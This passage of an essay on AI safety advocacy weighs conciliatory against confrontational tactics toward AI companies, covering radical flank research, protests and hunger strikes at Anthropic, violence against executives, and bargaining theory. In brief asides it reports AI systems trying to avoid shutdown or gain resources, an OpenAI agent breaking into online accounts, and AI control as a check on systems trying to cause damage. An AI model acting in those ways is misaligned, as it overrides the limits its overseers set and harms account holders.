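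Mike Levine answered that the opponents would attack anyone if it helped them win. As evidence of their cynicism, he said they had used money from Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, to accuse the New York politician Alex Bores of being too close to Palantir. He thought that seeking influence had at most organised an opposition that already existed, because an industry with this much money at stake would resist oversight from anyone.

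California offers some support for Levine. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #138 Part 2* that industry lobbyists had fought hard against AB 1064, a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, and that the governor had vetoed it. Such a fight can start without a movement about extinction. But Mowshowitz also remarked on how little the lobbyists had spent. Two trade associations had each registered nearly $200,000 for lobbying the legislature on all subjects in half a year, a tiny fraction of Leading the Future's opening funds. Levine can explain why AI companies resist regulation, but Shah's theory better explains why their allies so often name effective altruists when resisting it.

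### A shared worry becomes a party fight

Distrust can also outlast whatever caused it. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* defines a bad vibe as a raised estimate of the chance that others are acting in bad faith. If Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the opposite of everything she wants, she stops looking for an arrangement that suits them both. Advocates of cooperation fear that this could happen between political parties, and that arguments about AI would then persuade only people who already liked whoever made them.

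In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech he had given at a conference called The Curve, in which he said he was "deeply afraid". He described advanced AI as a real and mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine, and said that Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He made a modest policy request, that people in AI tell the public what worried them, ask how the public felt, and build policy from the answers.

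David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, responded by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve a company's interests, for example by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

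Clark's answer was friendly. He said that Anthropic had learned from working with start-ups, wanted rules with a threshold that would exempt them, and thought the federal government was the best place to make such rules. He ended by offering to work with Sacks and his team.

Mowshowitz believed that Sacks was deliberately trying to make a bipartisan issue partisan so that Republicans would support having no AI rules at all. He noted that polls showed almost no difference between the parties on the subject. "Do not take the bait," he told readers. He advised them to keep working with reasonable people they disagreed with and not to let anger at Sacks push them into siding with one party. He did not recommend gentleness, and he himself accused Sacks of lying and told him that he had dishonoured himself.

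#### What courtesy bought

Anthropic's experience is weak evidence that courtesy protects against political attacks. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had supported only light regulation aimed at the largest developers. It had asked California to weaken SB 1047 and then declined to endorse the result. The only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright was SB 53, a transparency measure that Sacks had praised the week before as a possible model for a national law. Anthropic had also lobbied against a proposal to block state AI laws without creating a federal framework to replace them, which gave Sacks a policy reason to oppose the company. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report, quoted an advocate named Steinhauser who thought Sacks was worried because the safety movement was growing. If so, Sacks would also have attacked a more polite movement of the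 same size.

Courtesy may have worked better on onlookers. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, said Anthropic's people were obviously sincere, although his company competes with theirs. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote a long and mostly critical response to AI safety organisations. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, and how often they spoke to people who use AI at work and at home. Mowshowitz disliked much of it but answered the questions one by one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Sacks had irritated, agreed with Krishnan that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of risk. This was a better conversation than the one Sacks started, though Krishnan offered no policy change.

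Some of the polarisation may come from what advocates ask for, however politely they ask. Mowshowitz thought that demands which looked crazy to outsiders, such as a decades-long pause, had played a key part in turning people against the movement. He was disagreeing with the researcher Wei Dai, who thought early advocates had not stressed enough that making AI safe might require a long pause.

A later review posted under *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* was more pessimistic than either. The reviewer argued that Americans are so divided into two camps that any prominent issue will become partisan unless the country changes how it votes. Advocates need prominence to pass laws, so they would have to accept some polarisation. The polls Mowshowitz cited suggest that voters had not yet split along party lines in autumn 2025. They are weaker evidence about politicians, who had more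 to gain from a fight.

### Announcing that a pause is negotiable

Cooperative signals pose an extra problem for a group that wants a pause. An online commenter who was glad that PauseAI existed still thought it damaging to say "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate". Opponents can quote only the first half and tell voters that the group wants to destroy America's main technological advantage. The group then gets a reputation for extremism, but it has less bargaining power than an extremist group would because the companies have heard that it will accept less.

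The commenter preferred the approach of most AI safety groups in Washington, which had asked only for basic reporting and transparency. Such a request is harder to attack, and winning it would still be worth something. The commenter admitted that keeping one's real position separate from one's public position sacrifices some honesty. Someone replied that if a whole movement asks for the same small thing, politicians never hear about the other options.

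Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed as Gabe had met many people who followed the commenter's approach. These people thought stopping progress towards AGI would be great but impossible. They feared that saying so would make others take them less seriously on feasible policies, so they chose their words tactically but avoided outright lies. Leahy and Gabe criticised them for much the same reasons that Alfour criticised advocates who keep quiet about extinction.

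Anthropic's experience in June 2026 supports the commenter's fear of selective quotation. Headlines dropped its conditions even though the journalists had no obvious wish to hurt the company, and an opponent would be less careful. But modest requests have not protected anyone very well either. SB 1047 contained no pause, yet the commenter complained of "tons of lying" in the campaign against it. Sacks attacked Anthropic when its main request was for transparency.

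A group like PauseAI has already taken the damage from calling for a pause, because the word is in its name. Adding that it will negotiate does little further harm, since opponents were going to ignore that part anyway, and a developer deciding whether to make a concession may take the offer into account. An organisation that has never mentioned a pause risks more by starting. Either kind of group can reduce the risk by offering a narrow trade, such as one PauseAI US could have offered OpenAI over military work. A general promise to be flexible is just as easy for opponents to quote, but it offers the developer less to accept.

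### What moderates learn from company staff

Shlegeris thinks contact with companies improves advocates' own thinking, though he agrees with the common complaint that moderates become too friendly with the companies. He uses "moderates" to mean people who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt and try to get them to spend a little more on safety. He calls people who want drastic restrictions, such as PauseAI and MIRI, "radicals".

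A moderate's audience knows the subject. The engineers Shlegeris talks to will find any weak step in his argument, and they will notice if he bluffs and think less of him. He expects that these conversations may change his mind. He also makes specific requests and can see whether anyone acts on them, so it is harder to fool him by pretending to agree. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they first have to catch. Shlegeris thinks this rewards confidence and slogans and has made many radical campaigners careless.

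He warned that he had written the post in under an hour and had not settled on an overall view. He added that good thinking habits do not prove that the moderates' strategy is right. He also said that he works outside the companies because he believes a job inside one carries substantial risks to a person's judgement.

Readers found problems with the information moderates get. One pointed out that a moderate gets feedback from reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies". Staff will challenge a bad technical claim, but they may never question the assumption that their company has to keep up with its rivals, and the moderate may gradually stop questioning it too. Another reader wrote that the better you know people, the harder it is to see them as doing harm, and thought this was the most basic cause of regulatory capture. Someone replied that moderates mainly meet the companies' safety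 researchers, who are not generally the ones doing harm. That reduces the problem, but safety researchers also have reason to think well of their employers.

Yudkowsky disputed the idea that moderates think more clearly. He cited work from Open Philanthropy around 2020 and 2021 that put the median date for AGI at about 2050 and the risk of disaster at 5%. He thought its authors believed these things because they sounded reasonable in their social circle. Other commenters showed that he had misdescribed one of the reports, and he accepted the correction. Shlegeris replied that the example was irrelevant because hardly anyone in 2020 was trying to get companies to change specific safety practices. Shlegeris was defending a way of working, and people can work moderately while holding extreme beliefs, as his own description of the companies shows.

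Moderates also have to watch what they say. Shlegeris agreed that this was a real drawback, but thought it harmed the wider discussion more than his own thinking, because he could speak bluntly in private. One reader thought that speaking bluntly only in private had a disadvantage too, because outsiders who might have corrected him never hear his blunt views. The public also hears less from the people who know most about a company, because they have a relationship with it to protect.

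It is uncertain whether any of this changes companies. When asked for examples of success, Shlegeris named AI control, a set of methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Companies were researching it, and Google DeepMind had included it in its safety plan. A sceptic thought the idea so obvious that the companies would have pursued it anyway. Someone else replied that companies under competitive pressure often skip obvious things. Ngo objected that big changes inside a company depend much more on internal alliances than on technical detail. If he is right, a moderate's expertise helps more with small requests than with persuading a company to slow down.

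The information is still worth having, and a confrontational campaigner can lose access to it. The July 2026 letter from AI company staff suggests that some insiders would have plenty to discuss with an advocate for slower development. A machine learning researcher who had left his career to volunteer for PauseAI disputed Shlegeris's picture of radicals. He said that a recent campaign had focused on specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the organisers had considered how its staff would feel. But he had struggled to get two-way conversations with people at the frontier companies, which he called a trade-off.

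## Dividing the roles between confrontational and conciliatory groups

The volunteer who struggled to get frank conversations with company staff had to give up some access in order to protest. A movement of many groups can avoid that choice because some can press the companies while others engage with them. People who favour this third position can agree with Elmore that protesters should keep their distance and with Shlegeris that somebody should be talking to the engineers, as long as different organisations do the two jobs.

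### How one group's pressure could help another

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most confrontational groups improve or damage the standing of its moderate ones. Under the definition in Haines's *Radical Flank Effects*, outsiders decide who counts as radical, based on how legitimate they find a group's aims, language and tactics. PauseAI may look radical compared with METR but moderate compared with Stop AI.

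Herbert Haines developed the idea from the American civil rights movement. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes his study of donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations as other groups became more radical, although many people had expected militancy to frighten those donors away. Records like these can't establish causation, since a radical group may turn to harsher tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting money and attention.

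The effect could reach an AI company indirectly, through a public that may find a moderate group more reasonable after seeing a radical one. It could also work directly, because the company may find it easier to settle with the moderate group than to keep facing the radical one. Suppose Stop AI is blocking a developer's doors to demand a permanent ban on superintelligence, while METR asks for access to models and the freedom to publish. METR's request would look mild by comparison, and refusing it might win the protesters some sympathy.

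Some advocates want more of this confrontation. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argues that researchers who warn against powerful interests are mostly ignored, and that movements then turn to sit-ins and blockades. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly argues that demanding a pause would widen the range of policies that politicians take seriously, even if they chose something else. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while building popular support. The abolitionists took twenty years to end the slave trade, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

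### Separate groups and a demand worth winning

The public and the company must both be able to tell the groups apart. PauseAI has made this easier by forbidding its members to break the law and by removing Stop AI's founders. Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that advocates can control a popular movement once they start it. He has also written that a popular strategy exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". This is a serious worry because the field is small and many voters have never heard of any of the groups.

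The moderate group also needs a demand worth winning. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said they had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won changes in policy. If moderate AI groups demand only a transparency report, a blockade for a permanent ban can win no more than that, so advocates of a pause should consider whether the report would make a pause any easier to get.

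Keeping the groups separate makes bargaining harder, because METR cannot promise that Stop AI will end its protests. A developer that settles with METR gets METR's approval but may still face protests. The groups could coordinate in secret, but then they would only be pretending to be separate, and a company that found out would have little reason to trust either of them. Animal welfare groups have often avoided this problem by both pressuring a company and negotiating with it themselves.

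### Radical tactics and radical aims

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the public route with two online experiments, the first on animal rights with 1,116 participants and the second on climate with 1,656. They recruited an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents for the first and drew on the same survey panel for the second.

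Every participant read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's aims and tactics independently to see which mattered. In the animal rights experiment, the second group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to using animals for food. Its members either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and offices, poured animal blood on streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. In the climate experiment, the group with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

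Radical tactics by the other group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. In the climate experiment, participants also became more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event. They saw its tactics as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The effect did not depend on which party participants supported.

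Radical aims did not significantly change support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. This counts against the idea that demanding a pause makes smaller requests look reasonable. PauseAI combines a drastic aim with lawful tactics, and in these experiments that combination did little to increase support for the moderate group. However, the researchers measured support for groups, and a demand could still change what legislators are willing to discuss.

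Stop AI has both a drastic aim and disruptive tactics. The table shows average support for the moderate group under each combination of aim and tactics, on a 7-point scale for animal rights and a 100-point scale for climate.

| Other group's aims | Animal rights, peaceful tactics | Animal rights, radical tactics | Climate, peaceful tactics | Climate, radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 | 68.4 | 73.5 |
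| Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 | 70.2 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, radical tactics helped the moderates less when the group using them also had radical aims. For animal rights, the gain almost disappeared. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.37), so they are only weak evidence that Stop AI would help moderates less than the headline result suggests.

In the animal rights experiment, the radical group's tactics reduced support for it from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. A movement that divides its roles this way gives up some of one group's popularity to increase another's.

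Simpson and colleagues pointed out that their method favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. With more time in between, people might confuse the groups. Opponents can also encourage this confusion. A moderate group can make the difference clearer by openly distancing itself from the radicals, which the fictional groups did not do.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

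Researchers have also looked for the same effect in a real campaign, outside an experiment. In November 2022, members of the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. The surveys covered Just Stop Oil, climate policy, and Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group with milder tactics.

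The share of people supporting Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise by 0.09 points, and identification with the group by 0.14, for each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil. Average awareness rose by only about 0.2 points, however, so on these figures increased awareness accounts for roughly a third of the tiny rise in average support. News of the annual UN climate conference, held at the same time, may explain much of the rest.

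Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower support for climate policies, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. So the public may have liked Friends of the Earth a little more without becoming more supportive of its goals.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed Just Stop Oil over three years of press coverage and polling. In their survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say with reasonable accuracy that it wanted to stop new oil and gas production. About 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. Berglund and colleagues found no sign that it had made people less worried about climate change, and credit it with helping to make new licences a political issue.

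Politicians did try to present the groups as one. Grant Shapps, then energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because Labour opposed new licences. Ministers and newspapers also used Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and in 2024 courts sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. An AI developer's allies could similarly link moderate advocates to confrontational groups. Sacks has already treated Anthropic's support for modest rules as part of a scheme to frighten people.

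In March 2025, Just Stop Oil announced that it was ending its disruptive protests because it had won a ban on new licences. Berglund and colleagues say nobody can know whether the parties would have acted differently without the group. The announcement at least shows that a very confrontational group can name a demand and stop when it believes it has won.

### Conflicting results and the missing evidence on companies

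Other experiments found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme actions reduced support further, and a moderate group did not benefit. Willer and Feinberg, who worked on the more encouraging study, had also run six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on causes including animal rights and opposition to abortion. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protests in those experiments made people identify less with the cause itself.

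*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with fake newspaper articles that produced different results. Among 485 people who read about a protest over sustainable food at a British university, the radicals' presence increased support for the moderates. Among 455 who read about an American campaign against fracking, the moderates did not gain support and the radicals lost it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers a study of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics turned people against the activists but not against the wider movement. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a study in which British adults read randomly selected real news articles about disruptive protests. The preliminary results were weak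 but mostly favourable to the cause.

The studies find fairly consistently that extreme tactics hurt the group that uses them. Their findings differ on whether anyone else benefits, and any benefit they do find is small. A moderate AI group has little reason to expect much help from protesters or to blame them for a large setback.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like these on AI protests. The closest evidence comes from two studies of messages, neither of which compared confrontational tactics with conciliatory ones. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also studied which descriptions of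 AI risk might mobilise the public.

The results on climate may not apply to AI, because people can only compare a moderate group with a radical one if they have heard of the radical one. After the M25 protests, 92% of those surveyed said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. By contrast, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put peak attendance at Britain's largest AI protest, in February 2026, at about 300 people. PauseAI had organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Some of the marchers cared more about artists' work or data centres than about extinction, so a passer-by would have had trouble telling which of the groups was the radical one.

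The biggest gap is that none of these experiments tested how companies respond. They all surveyed members of the public, and Simpson and colleagues deliberately left aside direct pressure on institutions. A four-point rise in public warmth towards METR would not obviously change a decision at OpenAI, because executives may care more about staff, customers, investors and legislators. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that radicals make refusal more damaging for a developer, which is the part of the theory that matters most for winning concessions.

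### Violence and the promise to avoid it

Confrontation also risks escalating into violence. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

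The attack is a problem for any plan that relies on keeping the groups apart, because reporters could still connect PauseAI to the suspect through a forum that anyone can join. Rogers thinks violence can bring down a whole movement because outsiders come to see all of it as tainted. The experiments are not evidence against her view. The moderates still gained when some of the fictional activists threw stones at employees' cars, but no one in those studies was frightened for a colleague or heard an opponent claim that the two groups were one.

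Renouncing violence is a cooperative signal that even the most hostile lawful group can send. The group promises a company's staff that its pressure won't turn violent, without offering them approval or an end to the campaign. Elmore could make this promise and still refuse to go to their parties. The promise also makes other dealings possible, since executives who fear for their families are unlikely to agree to meet.

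Almost every group has a reason to condemn an attack after it happens, so condemnation is less convincing than enforcing a rule when doing so hurts the group. PauseAI lost committed activists when it removed Stop AI's founders. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. A company has more reason to believe groups that enforce limits on their own people, though no group can promise to control everyone who reads its posts.

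### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported at least four arrests for blocking the front doors. One of those arrested was Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reported that AI researchers were among the protesters.

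Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from a hunger strike at the same building. He wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement. Davis (2026) wrote in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that several people had joined him in fasting on Thanksgiving. Another protester, Sky Parker, planned to fast for four days. Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December. Pho saw a gap between how urgent the danger is, according to AI safety advocates, and how open they are to drastic measures.

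Callender's terms are unusually clear. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could easily meet one of them by putting a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into accounts on four online services.

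Anthropic could also end the strike by halting all AI development and spending at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Governments could end it by ratifying a treaty, or by issuing an executive order in California or Washington against recursive self-improvement. Callender will also stop if he finds a better use for his time, if someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours, or if his health falls below limits he has set.

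The offer to leave in return for a warning would give Anthropic something for agreeing, which PauseAI US's small request in 2024 did not. Callender says he would then take the same demand to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which would reduce the disadvantage of moving first.

His demands are much stronger than his leverage. The strike doesn't block anything, and Anthropic can see from its health limits, though sensible, that it can wait. The company has already warned investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, but a notice on every product would reach customers who never read a prospectus. A moderate group could try to use the strike by asking for something smaller, such as a link from each product to the risks described in the prospectus.

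The earlier hunger strikes suggest that a reasonable demand isn't enough. In September 2025, Reichstadter asked Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and fasted for 30 days. Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, told Dazed that he had looked for something its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". He later wrote that a close colleague had passed his letter to Hassabis. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reported that neither company responded, even though Trazzi had asked for less than Reichstadter. One critic of the strikes argued that a hunger strike makes the target look like a villain if it refuses, which may attract attention but leaves an executive less room to agree without seeming to surrender.

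### The four points of disagreement

Dividing the roles does not settle the argument about cooperative signals, because the groups that deal with companies still have to decide what to offer. The positions part on four points:

1. Whether an assurance adds leverage. A promise to end protests can give a company a reason to concede, but only if the protests bother it.

2. Whether contact changes the movement more than the company. Shlegeris expects engineers to correct his mistakes and take up some of his ideas. Elmore and Alfour expect friendships and careers to change the advocates first.

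3. Whether the demand is one a company could grant. Anthropic can print a warning this week. A group that wants only a treaty has less to gain from a developer's goodwill, apart from help with lobbying.

4. Whether praise weakens outside pressure. Johnston expects credit for one company to push its competitors to follow. ControlAI fears that credit for vague promises lets companies look responsible without changing course. A moderate group's approval may be most of what a developer gets from a settlement, and the developer can show that approval to any legislator who asks why people are still protesting outside.

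## How threats and assurances produce concessions

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* (1966) that a threat cannot work without a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. His example was the warning "One more step and I shoot," which stops someone only if he believes he won't be shot if he stands still. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop. By this argument, a threat to protest needs a promise to call off the protest if the target complies, though campaigners often see that promise as something they give away.

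Schelling also wrote, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that bargaining can be polite or rude, and can happen without trust or goodwill, as long as there is some outcome that both sides prefer to hurting each other. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of threats against countries with nuclear weapons programmes, distinguishes the assurance that accompanies a threat from the message "I mean you no harm". Someone who makes a threat does mean harm, and promises only to hold back if the target complies.

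This supports the commenter on Elmore's essay who wanted groups to signal only how they would behave. Bargaining theory does not cover whether onlookers would mistake such a signal for approval.

### A rule for when a company concedes

Simple algebra shows how much an assurance is worth. Suppose a company is deciding whether to grant one demand. Let *c* be what the company would lose by granting it, and *d* the damage the campaign will do if it continues. Let *q* be the chance that the campaign continues if the company refuses, and *p* the chance that it stops if the company concedes. The company decides based on its own estimates of these values, which may be wrong.

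A company that refuses expects to lose *qd*. A company that concedes pays *c* for certain and still faces a chance of 1 − *p* that the campaign continues, so it expects to lose *c* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Conceding is cheaper when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*d* < *qd*

which rearranges to

*c* < (*p* + *q* − 1)*d*.

The right-hand side is the most the campaign can win. The bracketed term measures how much the company's choice changes its chance of further trouble. The four cases below all use *d* = 100, with numbers invented for illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI company.

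| What the company expects of the campaign | *q* | *p* | Limit on the cost of a concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will persist, and will probably stop if it wins | 0.9 | 0.8 | 70 |
| It will persist whatever the company does | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| It will stop if it wins, but will probably fade anyway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 |
| It would stop if it won, but has lost momentum after praising mere words | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 |

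A campaign that will continue whatever the developer does wins no concessions, and the limit stays at zero even if the damage, *d*, rises to 200. So a group that never says what would satisfy it can't make up for that by protesting harder.

By contrast, a campaign that will probably fade can credibly promise to stop if the company concedes, but the company can get nearly the same relief by waiting. Elliot Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic is probably an example, because it had published health limits.

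The last row starts from the campaign in the first row, but the group then praises the company for a speech about safety that makes no commitments. Executives conclude that the group's supporters will lose interest, and their estimate of *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This lowers the limit from 70 to 30, so the company will now refuse a demand that costs it 50, which it would have granted before the praise.

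These numbers illustrate ControlAI's complaint about giving credit for talk. With conditional credit, the company has to act first. If public approval is worth 10 to the company, and the group gives it only after a step that anyone can check, the approval offsets part of the cost and the limit rises from 70 to 80. The praise in Johnston's Popeyes example was also a reward, and it gave the chain some reason to expect relief.

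If *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, the company expects more trouble from conceding than from refusing. The limit is then negative, and the company will refuse even a demand that costs it nothing. This could happen if campaigners treat a first concession as proof that the company gives way easily.

The rule simplifies by assuming that the campaign does the same damage after a concession as after a refusal, and that executives weigh their risks by simple averages. It still shows that an assurance adds a lot of leverage to a strong campaign and almost none to a weak one, because the assurance multiplies the damage that the campaign can threaten.

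### What makes a promise to stop believable

A promise not to start something is easier to make credible than a promise to stop. Schelling used "deterrence" for threats meant to keep someone from acting and "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act. With deterrence, each day that the target behaves and nothing happens is more evidence that the promise is good. But someone who demands that an opponent move back a mile has to convince him that he won't then demand a second mile, which Schelling thought was hard to show in advance except through a long record of keeping one's word.

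Most campaigns against AI companies involve compellence, since they aim to change what a company is already doing. Getting a company to keep an existing policy is easier. A group can say that it will protest if the company drops a safety commitment, then show good faith by not protesting while the commitment stands.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested whether people are more willing to concede to a state that has kept its past agreements. The study asked 1,028 American adults to advise the US government in an imaginary crisis, in which China demanded that the US recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the agreement were about 13%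 less willing to resist, and they found its threat no less believable.

In terms of the rule, China's record raised *p* without lowering *q*. This is somewhat reassuring for campaigners who worry that keeping a bargain will make them look soft. But the participants were ordinary citizens reading about a government, and an executive may know much more about a protest group than the participants knew about China.

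#### When a stronger threat weakens the promise

Other ways of making a threat more believable can make the promise to hold back less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Cebul and colleagues found a mild version of it. When they described China as militarily superior, participants believed its threat more and its assurance less, but on balance became less willing to resist.

A campaign group's own supporters can create the dilemma. The group needs many angry supporters before a company will take it seriously, but it may then be unable to get them to stop. The more often its leaders say that a company can never be trusted, the harder it is for them to announce a settlement.

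Pauly identifies three main reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies. One is that the coercer uses the same punishment to enforce several demands. South Africa's leaders refused to give up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected economic sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. PauseAI US had the same difficulty with its small and large demands at OpenAI in 2024.

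The remedy is to attach a separate penalty to each demand. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the Obama administration separated its nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. A campaign group could run a separate protest for each demand, with its own name and date, so that a company can end one protest by meeting that demand alone.

A target may also fear that conceding will reveal something new. Iraq in the 1990s admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew about its weapons programmes. An AI company that lets outside evaluators publish their results takes a similar risk, because critics may use the results in their next campaign. Pauly suggests that those making a demand show the target how much they already know, so that it has less to fear from an admission. This would help with past misconduct but much less with a new model, since neither the company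 nor its critics may know what the tests will find.

The other fear is that someone else will carry out the punishment, which is a serious problem for a movement with many groups.

#### How good is the historical evidence?

Computer crime offers a clear example of a threat without an assurance. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for their return. Within a week, only about 300 victims had paid. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, many victims doubted that paying would restore their files, and the hackers did make little effort to restore them. The ransom was small and the damage was real, but *p* was close to zero. Some victims presumably also had backups, which gave them another reason not to pay.

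Pauly used captured recordings to show that Saddam Hussein came to think no amount of compliance would end the sanctions on Iraq. Saddam told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose the latter.

Adding new conditions during a negotiation can have the same effect. In autumn 1941, Japanese diplomats offered concessions to end an American oil embargo, and Pauly recounts that President Roosevelt answered with more demands, including ten on 26 November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would last whatever they did. Pauly accepts that no theory of bargaining can fully explain why Japan went to war.

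These cases make the argument plausible, though historians have to infer what leaders would have done if they had been offered a better promise. But Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, even though nobody had tried to assure it of anything. Pauly notes that the concession was partial and that Iran moved some of the work underground. A severe enough threat may win some concessions without much of a promise, but campaigners can't threaten AI companies with anything comparable to an invasion.

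Pauly counts 15 successes in 21 attempts to coerce countries over their nuclear programmes. He treats partial and temporary concessions as successes, so the count is a poor measure of how much those countries gave up.

#### Deadlines and relapses

An assurance needs a timetable. Schelling wrote that without a deadline, a demand for action is only a posture, and that too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. A campaign should therefore ask for something the company can do before volunteers get tired. OpenAI could have changed its usage policy in an afternoon. Information security work that takes months would need a different arrangement, such as a published schedule, with the campaign suspended while the company keeps to it.

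Suspending a campaign is usually better than ending it. Schelling thought that when compliance means continued good behaviour, the side making the demand needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume its pressure. A group that had permanently given up protesting in return for Anthropic's safety pledge would have had nothing left to bargain with when Anthropic abandoned it.

A company can also break a promise in steps so small that no single one seems worth a fight. Schelling called this "salami tactics". His example was a child who is told to stay out of the water but puts his feet in, then stands up, and is soon swimming out of sight. A group should decide in advance which changes would restart its campaign, or it may end up arguing over every small step.

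#### When a threat makes the target more stubborn

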